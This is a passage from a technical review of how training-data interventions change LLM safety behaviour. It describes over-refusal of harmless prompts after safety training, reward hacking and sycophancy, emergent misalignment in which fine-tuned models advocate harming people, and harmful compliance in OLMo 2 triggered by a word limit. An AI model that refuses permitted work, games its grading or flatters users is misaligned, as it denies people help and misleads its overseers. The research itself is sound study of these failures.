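XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that use similar words to harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts. WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

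| Change to the data | Examples | XSTest | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.6% | 64.4% |
| Aligned rewriting | Predicted-helpful | 25.2% | 76.4% |
| Aligned rewriting | Predicted-harmful | 36.8% | 73.2% |
| Aligned rewriting | Random | 50.4% | 68.4% |
| Opposed rewriting | Predicted-helpful | 25.2% | 28.8% |
| Opposed rewriting | Predicted-harmful | 42.0% | 34.8% |
| Opposed rewriting | Random | 44.4% | 30.8% |

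Luo and colleagues state that higher is better for every score, and interpret the fall in the XSTest score under aligned rewriting as over-refusal. If the score is the share of harmless prompts the model answered, its refusal rate on them rose from 48% to 75%.

But the WildJailbreak column makes far more sense as a refusal rate that nobody reversed. If it followed the same convention, training on refusals would have made the model more willing to answer harmless requests, and training on agreement would have made it much less willing. *Tulu 3* reports refusal rates for these prompts, with lower being better. The other rows also support this reading. Across the ten runs without opposed rewriting, the two scores have a correlation of −0.91, whereas two measures of willingness to answer harmless requests should be positively correlated.

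The XSTest scores are also hard to interpret. *Tulu 3* reports overall accuracy on all 450 prompts, but several of the scores here can't be fractions of 450. They are all multiples of 1/250, which suggests that the team scored only the 250 harmless prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) also uses only those prompts, but reports the share refused. The XSTest column here is probably not a refusal rate, because that would mean aligned rewriting halved refusals of harmless prompts on one benchmark while raising them on the other.

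The results for opposed rewriting are still hard to explain. If XSTest measures willingness to answer, the model trained on agreement refused 75% of the XSTest prompts but only 29% of the harmless WildJailbreak ones. Perhaps an empty promise to comply does not count as an answer on XSTest. With aligned rewriting, the model refused harmless requests more often on both benchmarks, so the conclusion about over-refusal is probably right.

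On this reading, the predicted-helpful set added 8.8 refusals per 100 harmful WildJailbreak prompts and 12 per 100 harmless ones. The trade-off is much worse if wrong refusals are counted on the harder XSTest prompts, where they rose by 26 per 100 for an average gain of 4.4 correct refusals. In the abstention test, the models wrongly declined about one more question for each one they correctly declined.

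Luo and colleagues measured an early checkpoint, and some of the over-refusal might have disappeared by the end of the run. Even the unmodified model seems to refuse almost half of the harmless XSTest prompts. After SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* handled 90.4% of all 450 XSTest prompts correctly, so it must have answered at least 83% of the harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusal probabilities while fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found over-refusal early in training, even on ordinary prompts.

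### How refusals spread

Over-refusal is common after safety training even when every label is correct. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that adding refusals of toxic prompts to the fine-tuning data raised the defence rate above 90% for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models also refused more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic.

A single training step shows how this can happen. Suppose the model trains on a harmful prompt $x$ with a stock refusal $r$, at learning rate $\eta$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the same refusal after another prompt $x'$ changes by

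$$\Delta \log p_\theta(r \mid x') \approx \eta\, g(x, r)^\top g(x', r).$$

Teaching a model to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" will often also raise the probability that it refuses "How do I blow up a balloon?" This is because the gradients for the same refusal after each prompt tend to point in similar directions, unless the model already treats the two prompts very differently. The training data needs to include helpful answers to similar prompts to lower that probability again.

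*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides evidence for this kind of spread. It extracts the features of harmful prompts that models associate with refusal, called triggers, and finds that models are more likely to refuse harmless prompts that are closer in meaning to these triggers. Training on harmless examples chosen to match the triggers reduced over-refusal and preserved the defence against jailbreaks. However, the evaluation mostly detects refusals by keywords, which can miss subtler ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies do little to explain why models with correct safety labels reject harmless queries.

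Luo and colleagues suspect that their target set was too broad. It also contained only prompts that the model should refuse, so an example could score highly even if it encouraged the model to refuse harmless prompts too. A developer could subtract the log-probability of refusing a matched set of harmless prompts from the target. Examples that raise both log-probabilities by the same amount would then score zero. Nobody has tested this version with rewriting.

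The replacement responses may also have caused part of the problem. If the original refusals explained what was wrong with a particular request, aligned rewriting replaced them with generic refusals.

### Varied and specific refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested how the wording of refusals in training data affects a model's responses to harmless requests. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They used a larger language model to rewrite the 256 safety responses in different ways but kept the prompts the same. The table shows the share of prompts that two of the models answered. The harmful prompts come from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark.

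| Response to harmful training prompts | Harmless XSTest, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless XSTest, Mistral 7B | Harmful, Llama | Harmful, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Reasons alone, generic | 66% | 69% | 2% | 3% |
| Reasons alone, naming the request | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

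Removing the phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and keeping the explanation nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered. Explanations that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than those that referred only to "this kind of behaviour". When Kim and Kim instead replaced the stock phrase with 15 differently worded refusals and kept the explanations, the share of harmless prompts answered rose less, from 39% to 55%.

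Opening every explanation with the same words makes the model answer fewer harmless prompts, even if those words have nothing to do with refusal. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", Llama answered 44% of the harmless prompts, compared with 71% without it. Kim and Kim think a fixed opening encourages a model to rely on superficial features of the prompt.

They tested this by adding the stock refusal only to responses whose prompts contained a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%, while choosing other words had almost no effect on those questions. The effect was less specific for "money", where the share of harmless questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 42% when any of the other four was chosen. There were only 50 questions per word, so small differences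 mean little.

These gains came with a modest loss of safety. Mistral answered 8% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on request-specific reasons alone, and none after training on the stock refusal with reasons. On four sets of harder prompts, including jailbreaks, the two methods were about equally safe.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to the Tülu data, because safety examples made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's training set and their models had no other safety training. But the comparison suggests that a language model could write a separate explanation for each selected prompt, in place of Luo and colleagues' 100 templates. The templates vary in wording but are generic by design, so they resemble the 15 varied refusals more than the request-specific reasons.

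Specific explanations would also help catch harmless requests that were selected by mistake. Luo and colleagues replaced the response of every selected example, and a template about safety rules fits a harmless request as easily as a harmful one. A writer asked to name the danger in a harmless request should find none, and the developer could then keep the original answer. A language model writing the explanations might invent a danger, so someone would still need to check a sample of them.

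## Removing or switching preference pairs in OLMo 2

Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled as better. The right response may already be in the pair but labelled as worse. A developer can then correct the pair by switching the labels, whereas someone has to write better refusals for SFT data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (February 2026, revised in April), Xiao and Aranguri compared switching labels with deleting pairs in the preference data of OLMo 2 7B. They had found that preference training made this model comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse.

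### The DPO loss

Preference training usually follows SFT. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train the language model on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, compares the model with a frozen reference, usually the SFT model that training starts from. The scaled preference margin of a pair is

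$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

It is positive if training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model has to stay to the reference. The loss on the pair is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

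This loss pushes $m$ up with strength $\sigma(-m)$, which is large when the model ranks the two responses wrongly and fades once it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate when trained without this factor.

Switching the labels reverses the sign of $m$ in the loss, so the switched pair pushes $m$ down with strength $\sigma(m)$. Giving the original pair a weight of $-1$ also pushes $m$ down, but with strength $\sigma(-m)$.

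| Margin $m$ | Original pair pushes up | Switched pair pushes down | Weight of $-1$ pushes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so $m$ is 0 for every pair and switching a pair has the same effect as giving it a weight of $-1$. After that the two methods differ. Once the margin has fallen to −2, the switched pair hardly pushes it down any further. The negative weight pushes it down harder than at the start, and nothing in the loss stops this, which is the usual problem with gradient ascent. If the rest of the data drive the margin up to 2, the switched pair pushes it down strongly, while the negative weight barely does.

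Label switching therefore lies between reweighting and rewriting. It adds no new text and changes only the sign and strength of the pair's gradient, as reweighting does. But it also gives the model something definite to learn, as rewriting does. It is mathematically equivalent to relabelling an example in a two-class classifier, with $\sigma(m)$ as the probability of the current label. At $m = 0$ this probability is 0.5, so switching shifts the gradient twice as far as deletion.

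### Harmful requests with a word limit

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter write-up of the study from Aranguri's employer, Goodfire, gives an example in which a user asks for a message spreading false information about a competitor. OLMo 2 7B refused this request every time, both after SFT and after DPO. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the SFT model still always refused, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Xiao and Aranguri call this distractor-triggered compliance, where a distractor is any harmless instruction about form, such as a word limit or a formal tone. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 has the same weakness, with a higher average compliance rate of about 25%.

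Nobody planted this behaviour, which makes it a more realistic test than the poisoned datasets common in attribution research. It seems to come from the way the Allen Institute built its 378,341 preference pairs. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote responses, and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the rejected one was chosen at random from the rest. When one model refused a harmful request and another followed all its instructions, GPT-4o sometimes scored the compliant response higher. In one such pair, the user asks for an insult in medieval British style. The preferred response begins "Hark, knave Toby", and the rejected one is a short refusal.

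### Ranking pairs by activation differences

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri compared directions in the model's internal activations.

1. They took 150 prompts on which only the combination of DPO model and distractor produced a harmful response.
2. For each prompt, they ran the harmful response and a harmless one from the SFT model through the SFT model, and averaged the activations at layer 20 over the response tokens. The difference between the two averages is the direction of the behaviour change. They averaged it over the 150 prompts to get one vector, $v$.
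3. For each training pair $d$, they computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and the rejected response, $v_d$.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of $v$ and $v_d$.

A pair ranked near the top should push the model in the direction it actually changed. As a check, the team added $2v$ to the SFT model's activations as it responded. The harmful response rate rose from 0 to 29% on requests with a distractor and barely changed on requests without one.

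The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, against $320 for a gradient-based selector and $500 for a judge model. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts. The team ran 8,000 prompts with and without a distractor on two models, 100 times each, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses. The judge-based ranking also used GPT-5-mini, and at its price per response, the scoring alone would cost about $2,000. The gradient-based selector also needs the 150 prompts but the judge does not, so the judge may well be the cheapest of the three for a single behaviour.

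### Deletion and switching at three sizes

Xiao and Aranguri deleted or switched the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs and repeated the whole DPO run from the SFT model each time. They tested each retrained model on 120 real user prompts that combine a harmful request with a distractor, sampling 100 responses per prompt. GPT-5-mini scored the responses and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample of 500.

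The gradient-based selector adapts LESS to DPO. The judge ranks pairs by how much more toxic the preferred response is than the rejected one, and in one variant it also scores instruction-following. A variant of the activation method scores each pair by its highest similarity to any of the 150 individual vectors. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the data unchanged.

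| Selector | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Activation, highest match | 4.98 | 5.86 | 4.52 | 6.52 | 6.34 | 1.77 |
| Gradient (LESS) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Judge, toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
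| Judge, toxicity and instructions | 3.17 | 3.52 | 4.25 | 7.42 | 6.27 | 2.53 |
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |

Deletion worked here, unlike in Luo and colleagues' SFT experiments. Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, 8% of the data, reduced harmful responses by 63%, and switching them instead reduced harmful responses by 78%.

No selector was best in every condition. With 3,000 deletions, both versions of the judge beat the activation ranking, and with 12,000 switches the gradient-based selector, LESS, did far better than the rest. The activation ranking was best at 30,000 for both interventions. Deleting 30,000 pairs with LESS worked much worse than deleting 12,000, and Xiao and Aranguri suspect this is because gradient scores measure only local sensitivity and become unreliable further down the ranking. But if the extra 18,000 pairs had been teaching the model to refuse,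 switching them should have done even more damage than deleting them, and yet switching all 30,000 gave one of the better results in the table. Chance variation between training runs may be the simpler explanation.

The published margins of error, between 0.2 and 0.5 points, don't cover that variation. They are roughly what 12,000 independent responses would give, but the data are 100 responses to each of 120 prompts. A prompt like the one about the competitor, with 95% compliance, could make up a noticeable part of the average. Random deletion gives a better idea of the noise. Removing a few per cent of the pairs at random should make almost no difference, yet the three results range from 6.67% to 8.18%. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so a gap of a point or so between two cells is weak evidence of a real difference.

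### Weak switching of small sets

Switching 3,000 pairs had a much smaller effect than deleting them. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise in the rest.

A minimum of this kind could explain why 3,000 new preferences for refusal add no benefit, but not why switching was worse than deletion. Switching also removes the bad pairs, and deleting the same 3,000 pairs lowered the harmful rate with every selector. By the gradient argument, switching them should have helped about twice as much as deleting them, at least early in training. The reversed pairs would have had to cancel most of the benefit of removal, and a shortage of good pairs doesn't explain why they would.

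The results at 12,000 pairs don't suggest a common threshold either. Switching the gradient-selected pairs brought the rate down to 2.57%, while switching the activation-selected pairs left it at 6.33%, although deleting the two sets had almost the same effect (3.10% and 3.30%). Noise probably accounts for some of this. It explains the results at 3,000 pairs less convincingly, because switching did worse than deletion for all five selectors, by 1.3 to 4.3 points. The five sets presumably overlap, though, so these aren't five independent results. The weakness of small switches has no good explanation yet, and repeating the runs at 3,000 pairs would be the obvious first step.

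### The effect of random switching

Switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the harmful rate from 7.63% to 4.96%, so the drop to 1.66% from switching selected pairs can't all be due to correcting mislabelled ones. Selecting the 30,000 pairs lowered the rate by 3.3 points more than choosing them at random when the pairs were switched, and by 3.8 points more when they were deleted. Switching came out ahead of deletion only because switching random pairs also helps. The comparison is a little unfair to switching, because the rate had less room to fall, but it doesn't support the idea that switching makes better use of the selected pairs.

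Random switching may help because it weakens preference training as a whole. When 8% of the labels are reversed, those pairs cancel the effect of another 8%, so the average push toward the originally preferred responses falls by about 16% at the start of training. DPO should then have weaker effects, both intended and unintended. The side effects mostly fit this explanation.

| Model | Harmful responses | GSM8K (maths) | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
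|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | near 0% | 53.8% | 14.4% |
| DPO, data unchanged | 7.63% | 72.5% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 random pairs deleted | 6.67% | 72.0% | 8.8% |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs deleted | 2.86% | 72.9% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 random pairs switched | 4.96% | 68.5% | 10.8% |
| 30,000 top-ranked pairs switched | 1.66% | 68.2% | 11.2% |

On all three measures, switching moved the model part of the way back to where it was before DPO. The model lost about 4 of the 19 points that DPO had added in maths, whichever pairs the team switched, but it lost none when pairs were deleted. DPO had also improved the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, but switching didn't lower that score.

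The rise in refusals of safe prompts from 6.8% to 11.2% is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to 11 of 250 prompts. The baseline rate was also probably low by chance, since all 24 retrained models in the main comparison refused more safe prompts than the baseline, including those that had only lost random pairs. The increase is about 3 points when measured against random deletion, which averaged 8.0% over the three sizes.

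### Pairs with debatable labels

Many of the 30,000 switched pairs were probably labelled correctly before the switch. The similarity scores follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution centred near zero, so the 30,000th-highest score is only about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The team doesn't report how many of the 30,000 pairs involve a harmful request.

The labels are debatable even at the top of the ranking. One of the five highest-ranked pairs in Goodfire's list prefers a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance to a refusal. Many developers would allow that poem, and switching the pair teaches the model to refuse it. A pair near the bottom of the ranking prefers a refusal when the user wanted a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. GPT-4o evidently made some grading errors that favoured compliance and others that favoured refusal, and the intervention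 corrects only the first kind.

A broader comparison favours deletion. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, used several automatic methods to flag unreliable pairs in four preference datasets, then removed the flagged pairs or switched their labels before training Llama 3 8B. Five of the methods came in both versions. Removal gave the higher average reward, as scored by a separate reward model, in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The most reliable method flagged a pair when more than half of six reward models disagreed with its label:

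| Dataset | Unchanged | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged pairs switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li examined 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any data on the products. Switching the labels doesn't fix these pairs or pairs where both responses are harmful, and it does damage if the original label was right. Their procedure also makes switching look more harmful than the OLMo 2 experiment does, because they ran SFT on the preferred responses before DPO. A wrongly switched pair therefore gave the model a bad response to imitate as well as a bad preference.

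Switching preference labels can help when the error is specific. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva et al. found that LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. Those pairs already contained a refusal that had lost the vote, so switching the labels made the refusal the preferred response, as a safety-minded developer would have chosen.

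### Dropping four source models

A cruder method gave the best result in the study. For each of the 20 models that wrote the responses, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of its preferred responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. With the highest-match version of the activation ranking, the four were InternLM-2.5-20B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o. Removing their pairs reduced the harmful rate by 85%, to 1.17%, and the GSM8K score was 74.2%, slightly above the baseline. The other rankings produced different sets of four, and removing those models' pairs gave harmful rates between 2.33% and 3.28%.

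This method removes far more data than the others. The four models wrote 92,622 of the preferred responses, a quarter of the total. If they wrote a similar share of the rejected ones, the method removed about 40% of the pairs. The models were not especially bad. Of InternLM-2.5-20B's preferred responses, 1.44% were in the top 3,000, compared with 0.79% for the dataset as a whole. Together the four models wrote 38% of the preferred responses in the top 3,000, so many of the worst pairs may have stayed in the data.

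Part of the improvement could come from the smaller dataset, because the harmful behaviour grows gradually during DPO and a run on 40% fewer pairs may end before it has grown as much. Removing a similar number of pairs from four randomly chosen models would test this, but the study has no such control. The method is still attractive for a developer with plenty of preference data, since it did not reduce maths performance and needs no decisions about individual pairs.

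### One behaviour in one model family

All of the retraining experiments study one behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. Xiao and Aranguri say this is because few other developers release their preference data and intermediate models, and because each test requires a full DPO run. The 120 test prompts also share a very specific format. The team found similar trends when they tested the retrained models with other distractors, but they used only ten prompts.

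Deletion suited this behaviour because the SFT model almost never showed it, so it was enough to stop DPO from teaching it. In OLMo 3 7B, the team found a group of harmful role-play prompts that the SFT model already complied with 39% of the time, and DPO raised this to 70%. Deleting the pairs responsible would mainly bring the rate back towards 39%, unless the remaining pairs that prefer refusals lowered it further. Switching the pairs could in principle reduce the rate more than deleting them, but the team did not retrain OLMo 3.

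Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, make the same general point that deletion can stop a model from learning a behaviour from the data but can't strengthen the opposite behaviour. They studied Dolci, the preference data of OLMo 3, and found that it too contains pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. All four models they trained on it, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, became more compliant with harmful requests. Reward shaping, which leaves the pairs unchanged and adds a term for refusal to the reward during training, worked most consistently as a remedy. A developer can increase that term until the model refuses more than it did before DPO. Their comparison did not include label switching.

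*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the activation ranking to another behaviour, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts. Deleting 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. The paper concludes that sycophancy is spread thinly over the data instead of coming from a small set of pairs. That may be right, but the replication also changed the method. It took the activations for the DPO model's responses from the DPO model itself, while Xiao and Aranguri used the SFT model for both responses. They had also tried taking those activations from the DPO model, but adding the resulting vector to the SFT model's activations produced harmful responses only 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the vector they used. So a small set of influential pairs may exist that the replication's ranking missed.

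## Deleting or correcting harmful rows in emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a well-behaved model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful examples, such as code with security holes, also starts to give harmful responses on unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues, who named the effect in 2025, found that their insecure-code model began to advocate harming humans. A later model of the same kind suggested expired medications to a user who felt bored. Researchers put this training data together themselves, so they know which rows (training examples) are harmful and can delete or correct exactly those. In the OLMo 2 preference data, nobody knows for certain which pairs taught the model to comply with harmful requests, so a weak result could always mean that the team changed the wrong ones.

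Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports has the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. Harmless versions of these datasets don't have this effect, so fine-tuning by itself is not the cause. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible explanation: the model already has a representation of a harmful character from earlier training, and strengthening that character is an easy way to fit the harmful examples.

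### Finding and deleting the harmful half

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used deletion successfully on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained conspiracy-laden political opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for one pass, and a judge model scored the models' responses from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were. They then ranked the rows with four selectors, removed rows from the top or bottom of each ranking, and trained again.

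One selector was the ordinary influence score, computed with EK-FAC. The team's own method, Concept Influence, keeps the formula but changes the target. In place of the probability of a particular response, it uses the strength of a trait in the model's activations $a_\ell$ at one layer. If the vector $v$ is the direction that represents the trait, the target is

$$f_v(x) = v^\top a_\ell(x).$$

Concept Influence is meant to avoid favouring rows that merely share words or topics with the response. In one test, a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence scores traced this response to clusters of rows about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to clusters about criminality and historical oppression.

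The other two selectors need no gradients. Projection Difference compares the training response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model would have written before fine-tuning, and scores the row by $v^\top[a_\ell(x,y) - a_\ell(x,y')]$. Vector Filter leaves out the second term and measures only how strongly the training response shows the trait. Both follow from Concept Influence after some drastic simplifications, such as replacing the curvature matrix with the identity. Scoring 1,000 rows took 57 seconds with Vector Filter, 142 with Projection Difference and almost 1,200 with either gradient-based method, not counting the time to compute the curvature.

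Removing the top-ranked rows generally lowered the trait score substantially, and removing the bottom-ranked rows raised it. Training on only the top 10–20% of rows could make a model more "evil" than training on all of them. With insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report a score of about 1 for the full dataset and around 10 for the selected subset. They found Concept Influence beat ordinary influence scores on all four datasets, although they call the two comparable in their abstract. Vector Filter did well on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which have little in common with the trait.

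Half the data was harmless, which made deletion an easy task. Removing 20% of the rows, all of them harmful, lowers the harmful share from 50% to 37.5%, whereas removing rows at random leaves it at 50%. Kowal and colleagues describe no random deletions, so their results mainly show that the selectors can separate harmful rows from harmless ones.

They also tested the selectors on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. The "evil" score rose with the amount of training data, so part of the benefit may come from training on less, and a comparison with a random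 5% would show how much.

### Deletion when every row is harmful

Paulo and colleagues tested deletion on training data that was all harmful, which is harder than when half the rows are harmless. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, and repeated each deletion with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order. After training on the career advice, about 45% of the model's responses were misaligned. Deleting a random 20% of the rows barely changed this rate. Deleting the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

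The influence scores therefore reflected real differences between rows that were all harmful. The safety classifier WildGuard was less useful here. Removing the rows it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. When the team mixed good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad rows almost perfectly and EK-FAC made more mistakes, but deleting rows by their EK-FAC scores was at least as effective. A row's influence on the model evidently depends on more than whether the advice is bad. Paulo and colleagues found that influential rows tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these properties only partly explained the scores.

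Even the best deletion left the model badly misaligned, because very few rows are enough to cause misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 rows, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Training on the most influential 5% gave a misalignment rate of about 60%, and a different selection of 5% gave about 20%. Deleting a fifth of such a dataset therefore still leaves 16 times as many harmful rows as are enough to misalign the model.

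The rankings also transferred less well between models than in the abstention experiments, where scores from a one-billion-parameter model worked for larger ones. For choosing which rows to remove for OLMo 3, scores from other models were generally less effective than its own. On the car advice, scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, but on career and education advice the correlation was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement between models.

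### Correcting the same rows

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) compared deletion and correction without relying on a selector. The training data contained 6,849 medical questions answered with bad advice and 6,849 ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset. Epifano drew random sets of 10%, 25% and 50% of the bad rows, then either deleted each set or replaced its answers with corrected ones, leaving all other rows unchanged.

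A Gemini model wrote the corrections. It was instructed to give accurate and safe advice, to keep the original's tone, format and approximate length, and not just to refer the user to a doctor. Each row therefore got its own specific answer, unlike the generic templates that Luo and colleagues used for abstention and refusal. On a 100-point scale of how bad the advice was, the average fell from 81 to 1.7.

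Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter in one layer. He trained three models on each version of the data, using the same three random seeds each time, and asked each model 56 open-ended questions 20 times. A response counted as misaligned if it was coherent and a judge model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. With the data unchanged, the misalignment rate was 28.5%. The table gives changes in percentage points, and also covers a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and risky financial advice in place of medical advice.

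| Setting | Bad rows changed | Effect of deletion | Effect of correction | Correction minus deletion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | −0.1 | −3.7 | −3.6 (about −9 to +2) |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-14B | 25% | −1.7 | −9.0 | −7.3 (−13.2 to −1.5) |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | −2.2 | −14.4 | −12.3 (−14.5 to −10.0) |
| Medical, Gemma 4 12B | 25% | −0.7 | −5.9 | −5.1 (−6.7 to −3.6) |
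| Financial, Qwen2.5-14B | 25% | −4.0 | −18.9 | −14.9 (−26.4 to −3.4) |

(Epifano reports a p-value of 0.10 for the first difference, from which the approximate interval follows.)

Correction did better than deletion in all five comparisons, and clearly in four. It also beat deletion in those four under two other judge models. Some of the intervals are very wide because each comes from only three pairs of runs and so extends 4.3 standard errors in both directions. The results don't prove that deletion has no effect, since the interval for deleting 25% of the medical rows runs from −5.4 to +2.0, but deleting half of the bad advice brought only a 2-point improvement.

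Correction also improved the medical advice. On 200 held-out questions, a judge scored the answers 12.9 points higher after correcting 25% of the rows than after deleting them, and 26.1 points higher at 50%. Every model that Epifano tested on multiple-choice medical exams scored within a point of the original model, even though the quality of their written advice differed by more than 50 points.

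Another experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. The model did not become broadly misaligned, so the experiment tested only the trained behaviour. Deleting a quarter of the examples left the hacking score at about 63 out of 100. Replacing them with honest attempts lowered it by 21.0 points, with an interval from 7.9 to 34.0. Epifano classes the result as unresolved because the reduction fell just short of the 21.3-point threshold set in advance.

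### Corrected content or more good data

Correction removes bad answers and adds good ones, so its advantage over deletion could come from adding good data anywhere, or from the text being new. New wording alone doesn't seem to help. When Epifano had 10% of the bad answers paraphrased with their errors intact, the misalignment rate was 29.6%, slightly higher than with the data unchanged (the interval for the difference was −1.0 to +3.3 percentage points). Using the good answers that came with the dataset gave 25.1%, close to the 24.8% for the new corrections.

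To test the effect of good answers to other questions, Epifano deleted 25% of the bad rows and added an equal number of these answers. Some of the questions were new medical ones. Others came from Stack Exchange forums on home improvement, bicycles, the outdoors and pets, and their answers came from either a language model or the original forum replies.

In most of the results, the model's behaviour changes in proportion to the share of each kind of response in the data, as it did in the example of the hundred unanswerable questions. Every medical row in the unmodified data gives bad advice, so all the remaining advice is bad however many rows are deleted. Correcting rows lowers the share of bad advice. The prediction in the table multiplies the original rate of 28.5% by the share of bad advice among all the advice rows, ignoring the general conversations.

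| Change to the data | Bad share of advice | Predicted misalignment | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10%, 25% or 50% | 100% | 28.5% | 28.4%, 26.8%, 26.3% |
| Correct 10% | 90% | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| Correct 25% | 75% | 21.4% | 19.5% |
| Correct 50% | 50% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Delete 25%, add good answers to new medical questions | 75% | 21.4% | 23.1% |
| Delete 25%, add model-written answers to forum questions | 75% | 21.4% | 21.8% |
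| Delete nothing, add model-written answers to forum questions | 80% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| Delete 25%, add people's answers to forum questions | 75% | 21.4% | 26.3% |

The rule was fitted after the results were known, and each measured rate could easily be a few points off. But it explains why deleting bad rows has so little effect. It also explains why 295 rows of bad advice were enough for Paulo and colleagues, since a small dataset made up entirely of bad advice has the same share of bad rows as a large one.

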